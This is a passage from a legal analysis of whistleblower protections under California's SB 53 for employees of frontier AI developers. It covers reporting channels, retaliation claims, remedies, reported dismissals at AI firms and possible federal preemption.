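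The two sections also treat trade secrets differently. Section 1102.5(g) excludes employer actions against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications, but section 1107.1 has no such exclusion. If a security engineer who is a covered employee attaches a confidential test protocol to her report, the company cannot rely on section 1102.5(g) to defeat her claim under section 1107.1. A recruiter who attaches the same protocol is in a weaker position under section 1102.5. A court might read the exclusion narrowly, because otherwise an AI company could defeat many violation reports by calling its safety tests trade secrets. The recruiter can reduce the risk by identifying the broken promise and letting the Attorney General request the technical documents.

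### Notice to covered employees

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must clearly notify covered employees of their rights and responsibilities under section 1107.1. The section sets out two ways to do this:

1. The developer displays a notice at all times in every workplace it maintains, gives new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically sends one to those who work remotely.
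2. The developer gives each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and ensures that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

The second method requires the company to decide who its covered employees are, unless it writes to everyone. An employee who has signed an acknowledgement can use it as evidence that the company regarded her as covered, which the company would struggle to deny after dismissing her. An employee who received no notice may still be covered, because the statutory definition depends on her responsibilities.

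A company that relies on a poster to tell employees about their rights needs one that explains their right to report dangers. California already requires employers to display a general whistleblower notice. The Division of Labor Standards Enforcement's version, *Whistleblowers Are Protected* (2021), encourages employees to report violations of laws and regulations. An AI researcher who read only that notice could wrongly conclude that she had no right to report a danger that didn't violate any law.

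### The anonymous internal process

Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which the Act calls a "reasonable internal process." Covered employees need only a good-faith belief to use it.

The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. It therefore needs a way to reply to people who report anonymously, such as an online inbox they open with a code. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation, so the updates could continue for a year without a conclusion.

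At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for those officers and directors to claim ignorance. If the board reads in March that staff skipped a promised test, and the company announces in April that it followed its framework, the company will have difficulty arguing that it made the statement in good faith.

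If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share the report does not apply to that person. The literal wording allows the company to withhold the report from the accused person but does not forbid sharing it with them. A process that let a chief executive oversee the investigation of his own conduct could hardly be called reasonable, but the Act does not say this expressly.

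LawAI criticises the Act for saying too little about what "reasonable" means. It warns that employees may avoid a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report. It also expects companies to be able to identify who made many of the reports, since the Act does not explicitly forbid them to try. If only five people saw a test result, the company can soon work out who reported it anonymously. Opening the channel to all staff makes this harder.

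The Act does not give other employees a right to use the channel. If the company lets them use it, section 1102.5 should protect their reports of violations, because the people who run the channel have authority to investigate. A report of danger from one of these employees, such as a recruiter, would remain unprotected.

AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before reporting a serious concern internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most employees probably tell a manager first, so that figure does not show that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones.

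### What companies have published

SB 53 does not require developers to publish their internal reporting policies, and most have not. In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees".

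OpenAI has published the most about its reporting policy, which it revised on 12 January 2026. The policy covers contractors as well as employees and offers an anonymous Integrity Line that the compliance team manages. It lists the Attorney General's hotline as a place to report breaches of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues", and Congress among the outside authorities to which staff may report without retaliation. An OpenAI employee who wrote to a senator could cite this promise, although a court might not treat the policy as a contract.

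Under its policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises to tell the employee when it has finished its review, which it says is not a formal investigation. A report of danger would normally be handled as a safety concern, for which OpenAI mentions no monthly updates in the policy.

AIWI found that the policy also leaves out other provisions of the Act, including the quarterly reports to officers and directors and the separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. These omissions do not prove that OpenAI is breaking the law, because it may do these things without describing them in the policy. AIWI also suggests that OpenAI may regard all its staff as covered employees, since the policy does not restrict who can use the anonymous line. That inference is generous, because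 a company can open a channel to everyone without conceding that everyone has the statutory rights of a covered employee.

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, on noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI reports that Anthropic takes anonymous reports under this policy through an outside service, NAVEX, and handles other violations of law under unpublished policies. Because the Responsible Scaling Policy is not Anthropic's SB 53 framework, an employee who discovers a breach of the framework would have to look to the unpublished policies for the right procedure. Anthropic may well have a procedure that meets the Act's requirements, but the public cannot check.

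### After a report reaches the Attorney General

A covered employee may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline for either kind of report. The hotline predates SB 53. Section 1102.7 of the California Labor Code describes it as a service for people with information about possible violations of law or of a company's fiduciary duties. The Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation.

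If a whistleblower reports that a company broke its framework, the appropriate authority is the Attorney General, because only he can enforce the Act. If the reported danger breaks no law, the appropriate authority is unclear. LawAI observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, that OES has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. If the state's public nuisance claim against OpenAI succeeds, the Attorney General would have a basis for acting on some dangerous conduct that SB 53 does not prohibit.

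During the initial review of a hotline call, the Attorney General or the agency that receives the call must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and her employer. LawAI therefore overstates the problem when it writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirements. But the duty applies only during the initial review and only to information that comes through the hotline, so a letter to the Attorney General's office may not qualify.

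Covered employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so neither a journalist nor the company can obtain one through a records request. The exemption does not mention violation reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, so those would be exempt only if one of the Act's general exemptions applied. The exemption also does not stop the Attorney General from sharing a report voluntarily. Reports to federal agencies fall under federal records law.

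Before the Attorney General passes a covered employee's report to other parts of government, he must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This list does not include the employee's confidentiality, although the California Legislature included it in the rules for the annual report. The transmission provision does not require him to remove the employee's name first. An employee who fears exposure could leave out identifying details, but that may make the report harder for an investigator to check.

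The Act requires a large developer to give monthly updates to an employee who reports through its internal process. It does not require the Attorney General to tell an employee what happened to her report, so she may learn less about the response if she reports to the state than if she reports to her employer.

### How many reports, and who can assess them

As of August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, showed no filing by the Attorney General. His first annual report on covered employees' disclosures is not due until 1 January 2027, so the number of disclosures made during the Act's first year may not be known until then.

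The report may not give the full number of disclosures, because it is required to cover only those the Attorney General has reviewed. It goes to the Legislature and the Governor, but the Act does not expressly require him to publish it. He must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If only two or three people have come forward, even a short description of their concerns could identify them, so the first report may contain little more than a count.

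The state's ability to judge these reports is also in doubt. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that California's expertise in AI "barely exists" but that the Act may force the government to build it. The article cites an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues, but they are also among those most likely to use the Act.

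A January 2026 Mondaq article reported that, although the Act had taken effect, OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime. LawAI recommends that OES and the Attorney General work closely together and obtain specialist help.

The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that his office can bring a complicated case about AI systems, but that case concerns an attack that had already happened. A danger report may require officials to decide within days whether an unpublished test result makes a model too dangerous to release, and they may have only one employee's account as evidence.

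## Retaliation claims: what an employee must prove and can win

If a frontier developer punishes an employee for making a report, SB 53 leaves her to bring the claim herself. The Act's penalties of up to $1 million apply to a developer's breaches of its own safety duties, not to retaliation.

Suppose an evaluation engineer works for a large frontier developer whose framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release. On 1 June she finds that the company has released a model without the test, and she emails her manager, the head of safety, about it. On 13 July, six weeks later, the company dismisses her and says her work was poor. She loses $1.2 million in company shares that she would have received over the next three years. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess dangerous capabilities.

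### Showing that the report contributed

Section 1107.1(g), as FindLaw publishes it, divides the burden of proof between the two sides. The engineer must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. It does not have to be the main reason. If the company was cutting costs and her manager chose her partly because of the email, she has met that burden.

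She must also show that the company knew about the report. Her email to the manager proves this, but if she had only called the Attorney General's hotline, she would need evidence that the company found out. Section 1102.5 is broader because it also protects an employee whose employer merely believes she has made a report or may make one. She could rely on it if the company had wrongly blamed her for a colleague's anonymous report. Section 1107.1 refers only to retaliation "for disclosing" information.

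The six-week gap is evidence, but a company can call it a coincidence. Her case would be much stronger if she had received a good performance review in April and her manager had stopped inviting her to release meetings in June.

### The 90-day presumption

California law sometimes presumes that an employer has retaliated if it punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected act. The engineer lost her job after 42 days, but it is unclear whether the presumption applies to her.

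*Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, the California Department of Industrial Relations' list of laws that the state Labor Commissioner enforces, lists the presumption under section 98.6 of the Labor Code and the equal pay law, but not under section 1102.5. Section 98.6 forbids retaliation for conduct covered by several other parts of the Labor Code, including Chapter 5, which contains section 1102.5. An employee who reports a violation of law can therefore add a claim under section 98.6 and use the presumption there.

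That route does not cover section 1107.1 because it is in a separate chapter, 5.1 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*). But section 98.6 also protects employees who exercise any right under the Labor Code, which arguably includes making a report under section 1107.1. The company could respond that the Legislature copied several features of the older whistleblower law into section 1107.1 but left this one out.

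The engineer can avoid the question because section 1102.5 also protects her. She reported a breach of the framework, which is a violation of law. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would have to rely on the weaker argument.

The presumption may also help the engineer less than it seems. Some California presumptions only require the other side to produce evidence, and they disappear once it does. If this is one of them, the company could remove it by producing the manager's notes about her poor work, and she would again have to rely on the timing and her other evidence.

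### What the company must then prove

Once the engineer shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. In California, that standard requires evidence that makes a fact highly probable. If a jury thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her without the report, the company would lose.

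Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets the same two steps, in almost the same words, for claims under section 1102.5. The leading case on section 1102.6 is *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor had told him to mix unpopular paints in the wrong colours so that the company would not have to buy them back from a shop. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, saying he had missed his sales targets.

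A federal trial court ruled for PPG under a test that federal courts use in discrimination cases. Under that test, the employer only has to state a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that section 1102.6 replaces this test. An employee can win even if the employer's reason is genuine, as long as the report also contributed to the employer's action and the employer cannot prove that it would have done the same for that reason alone.

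A court would almost certainly apply *Lawson* to section 1107.1, because the two provisions are worded so similarly. The table shows what evidence might decide the engineer's case, depending on the reason the company gives.

| Company's reason | Evidence that would help the company | Evidence that would help the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | Written warnings from before 1 June | A good review in April and no warning until after her email |
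| Job cuts | A list from May of posts to close, including hers | The company hired someone else for the same work in August |
| Mishandling confidential information | It had dismissed other employees for the same conduct when they had reported nothing | It began to examine her messages only after her email |

Confidentiality is the hardest of these reasons to assess. If the company dismissed the engineer for sending a test log to the Attorney General, its reason would not be independent of her protected report, because sending the log was the report. If she had also sent the log to a friend at a research institute, the company would have a separate reason, but it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her for that alone.

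OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages. The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. They had been arguing inside the company against new model designs that might be harder to understand or control.

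According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said in a statement that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns" and that the investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

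Under SB 53, the researchers would first have to identify a protected report. Talking to an outside researcher would not count. Their complaints to managers might, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the designs posed a specific catastrophic danger or that OpenAI had broken the Act. If they could show that such a complaint contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them for the messages alone. How OpenAI treated other staff would then matter a great deal. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so the researchers could ask why it did not forgive them, and the company would have to show that their conduct was worse than a mistake.

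In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, citing unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. California's burden of proof partly addresses this problem. An employee does not have to prove that the company's reason is false, but does have to show that the law protected the original complaint. One of the executive's concerns, child safety, is outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so she would probably need to have reported a violation of some law.

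### Whether section 1107.1 forbids dismissal

A company could use the odd wording of section 1107.1(a) against the engineer. The subdivision forbids a developer to have or enforce any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that stops a covered employee from reporting, "or retaliates against" her for having reported. Grammatically, the subject of "retaliates" is the rule or contract. On this reading, the section forbids a policy of punishing whistleblowers but does not forbid a manager to dismiss one.

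The verb form supports the company, because the text should have read "or retaliate" if the Legislature had meant that a developer shall not retaliate. The company could add that section 1102.5 bans gag rules in one subdivision and retaliation by the employer in another, so the Legislature knew how to ban retaliation clearly.

The rest of section 1107.1 makes little sense if the section covers only written rules. Subdivision (g) requires the developer to prove that "the alleged action" against the employee would have occurred anyway, which implies that an action such as a dismissal can violate the section. Under subdivision (h), courts must consider whether a violation will discourage other employees from using their rights, and a developer may still discipline or dismiss an employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The Act must also be construed liberally, which supports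 the engineer because a law that protected whistleblowers from policies but not from dismissal would achieve very little.

A court would therefore probably read the section as a ban on retaliation by the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes employees as "expressly shielded from retaliation". That is the section's likely effect, but "expressly" is too strong.

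The company's argument is weaker still if it dismisses an employee for breaking its confidentiality rules by sending information to the Attorney General. That dismissal enforces a policy that prevents a protected report, which the section forbids even on the narrowest reading.

The engineer hardly needs to win this argument, since she can also sue under section 1102.5. It matters more to a covered employee who cannot use that section because the danger she reports breaks no law. If the company dismissed her, she could also bring a common-law claim for dismissal in violation of public policy. The company would struggle to deny that state policy protects covered employees who report dangers, regardless of the subdivision's grammar.

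### Injunctions and legal fees

A trial may take years, so the engineer would most urgently need protection in the meantime. Section 1107.1(h) allows her to ask the superior court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, which could require the company to take her back until the case ends.

A California court considering a preliminary injunction normally weighs the applicant's chance of winning at trial against the harm each side would suffer. Under section 1107.1, a dismissed employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. If three of her colleagues testified that they had stopped raising concerns since her dismissal, their testimony would support an injunction even though their silence does not harm her personally. The researchers OpenAI dismissed have said that their former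 colleagues are now in this position.

The company might object to giving an employee it distrusts access to its models. The section requires "appropriate" relief, so a court could order the company to pay her salary and let her shares continue to accrue without restoring all her access. The company could still dismiss her for something unrelated to the dispute.

An appeal would not suspend the injunction. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order that compels someone to act, such as an order to reinstate an employee, but Section 1107.1(i) overrides that rule. A company therefore could not keep the engineer out of her job merely by appealing.

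If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. This could persuade a lawyer to take a case in which her losses are small compared with the cost of suing a large company. But the award is discretionary and requires a "successful action". Borkenheim, in *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law*, reports that a Court of Appeal held that an employee suing under the general whistleblower law has not prevailed if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway. SB 53's fee provision is similar, so an engineer who proved that her report contributed to her dismissal could still have to pay her own lawyer if the company proved it would have dismissed her anyway.

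### Damages and lost shares

Section 1107.1 does not mention damages. LawAI writes that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to them. That is probably right for the engineer, but it is harder to establish for someone who reported only a danger.

Whether an employee can recover damages again depends on the chapter. Section 1105 of the Labor Code preserves an injured employee's right to recover damages for violations of "this chapter", which means Chapter 5, including section 1102.5. It does not apply to Chapter 5.1, which contains section 1107.1. An employee who made only a danger report could argue that section 1107.1 must allow damages because it provides for a "civil action" and shifts the burden of proof to the employer. The company could reply that the section lists only fees and injunctions as remedies. A common-law claim for wrongful discharge would avoid this dispute, because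 damages are its ordinary remedy. Section 1107.1(j)(2) allows an employee to combine the section's remedies with those of other state laws.

Suppose the engineer earned $25,000 a month and the trial begins 18 months after her dismissal. Six months after the dismissal, she found a job that pays $20,000 a month. She would have earned $450,000 at the old company and has earned $240,000 at the new one, so she has lost $210,000 in pay.

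Her shares are worth more than that. At $400,000 a year, she would have received $600,000 of them by the trial, and she has a good argument for recovering this sum because the shares were part of her pay. Whether she recovers the remaining $600,000 depends on whether the jury believes she would have stayed for another year and a half. The company would probably subtract any shares from her new employer, and the two sides might dispute the share price, especially if the company's shares are not publicly traded.

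Equity can be an employee's largest loss. Sayidali and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo had already earned his equity, but the engineer had not yet earned hers, so she can recover it only by showing that her dismissal was unlawful.

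### The $10,000 penalty

An employer that retaliates in violation of section 1102.5 may also have to pay each affected employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI notes that SB 53 left this amount unchanged. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes, and LawAI argues that the penalty will not deter companies with revenue above that level.

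A company could therefore owe up to $1 million for skipping the engineer's test but only $10,000, plus her damages, for firing her because she reported it. LawAI acknowledges that damages are the larger threat, and a company may fear publicity and the disclosure of its internal messages more than either.

The engineer could take her complaint to the Labor Commissioner, generally within one year, instead of going to court. The Department of Industrial Relations' list, dated June 2026, includes sections 98.6 and 1102.5 but not section 1107.1. The omission may be an oversight. Section 1107.1 refers to administrative proceedings and to the procedure for reviewing the Commissioner's citations, which suggests the Legislature expected the Commissioner to have a role.

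### Lawsuits so far

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 was publicly known by early December 2026. The Attorney General's case against OpenAI, as described in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, does not concern the treatment of employees.

In the closest case, Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge in Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, he claims that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

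Kim lost his job in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on older law. Section 1102.5 covers only violations of law, which may explain why he alleges in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. However, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, describes the section as also covering threats to public health or safety.

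Kim also says he forfeited equity, and he seeks compensatory and punitive damages. If he wins, the court's treatment of the equity could guide later claims under SB 53.

Some claims under section 1107.1 may never appear in public court records, because many employers require staff to sign agreements that send disputes to a private arbitrator. Section 432.6 of the Labor Code forbids employers to make such agreements a condition of employment, but a court order prevents the Labor Commissioner from enforcing that ban where federal arbitration law covers the agreement.

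### Federal contracts and federal law

SB 53 gives way to a frontier developer's contract with a federal body wherever the two strictly conflict, and to federal law wherever that law preempts (overrides) it.

The contract exception probably would not affect the engineer, whose report concerns a commercial release. But suppose she had tested a version of the model for the Department of Defense under a contract that barred anyone from giving the results to state officials. Her report to the Attorney General would conflict directly with that term, and she could lose SB 53's protection for it. The Act would still protect an email to a manager who was entitled to see the results, because the exception applies only "to the extent" of a conflict with the contract. A separate federal law protects employees of defence contractors who tell certain officials, including members of Congress, about a substantial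 and specific danger to public health or safety.

Preemption could affect many more employees. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself suspend any state law, and SB 53 was still in force in the autumn of 2026. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress could displace it.

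In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft targeted state laws on how companies build models and left state rules on the use of AI in place. The two representatives later split it into several bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise California's frontier safety law, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

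The whistleblower provisions might survive such a law, but section 1107.1 would protect far fewer violation reports. These must concern a breach of SB 53's duties, and a developer can hardly breach a duty that federal law has overridden. If the new federal law itself required the company to follow its safety plan, the engineer could still use section 1102.5, which also protects reports of federal violations. Danger reports do not depend on the developer's duties, so they would remain protected unless Congress also overrode that part of the Act.

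By December, broad preemption had become less likely. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on a Senate bill had stalled by late September, and in November Democrats won control of both chambers, starting in January. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state AI laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

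### The proposed federal whistleblower law

The same deadline applies to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Senator Charles Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Obernolte is a co-sponsor in the House. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

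The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. According to Legal 500, the danger does not have to involve a minimum number of casualties. Employees would have six years to bring a claim.

The federal bill would matter less to the engineer than to colleagues whom SB 53 leaves out. A contractor who noticed the same missing test could report it without needing a court to treat him as an employee, provided that the omission counted as a violation or a failure to respond under the federal definitions. A researcher who resigned before contacting the authorities would also have clearer protection. SB 53 would still have an advantage for some reports, because a company that skips a test its framework requires violates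 California law even if the omission is harmless. The federal bill, as Legal 500 describes it, would not by itself make the company follow its framework.
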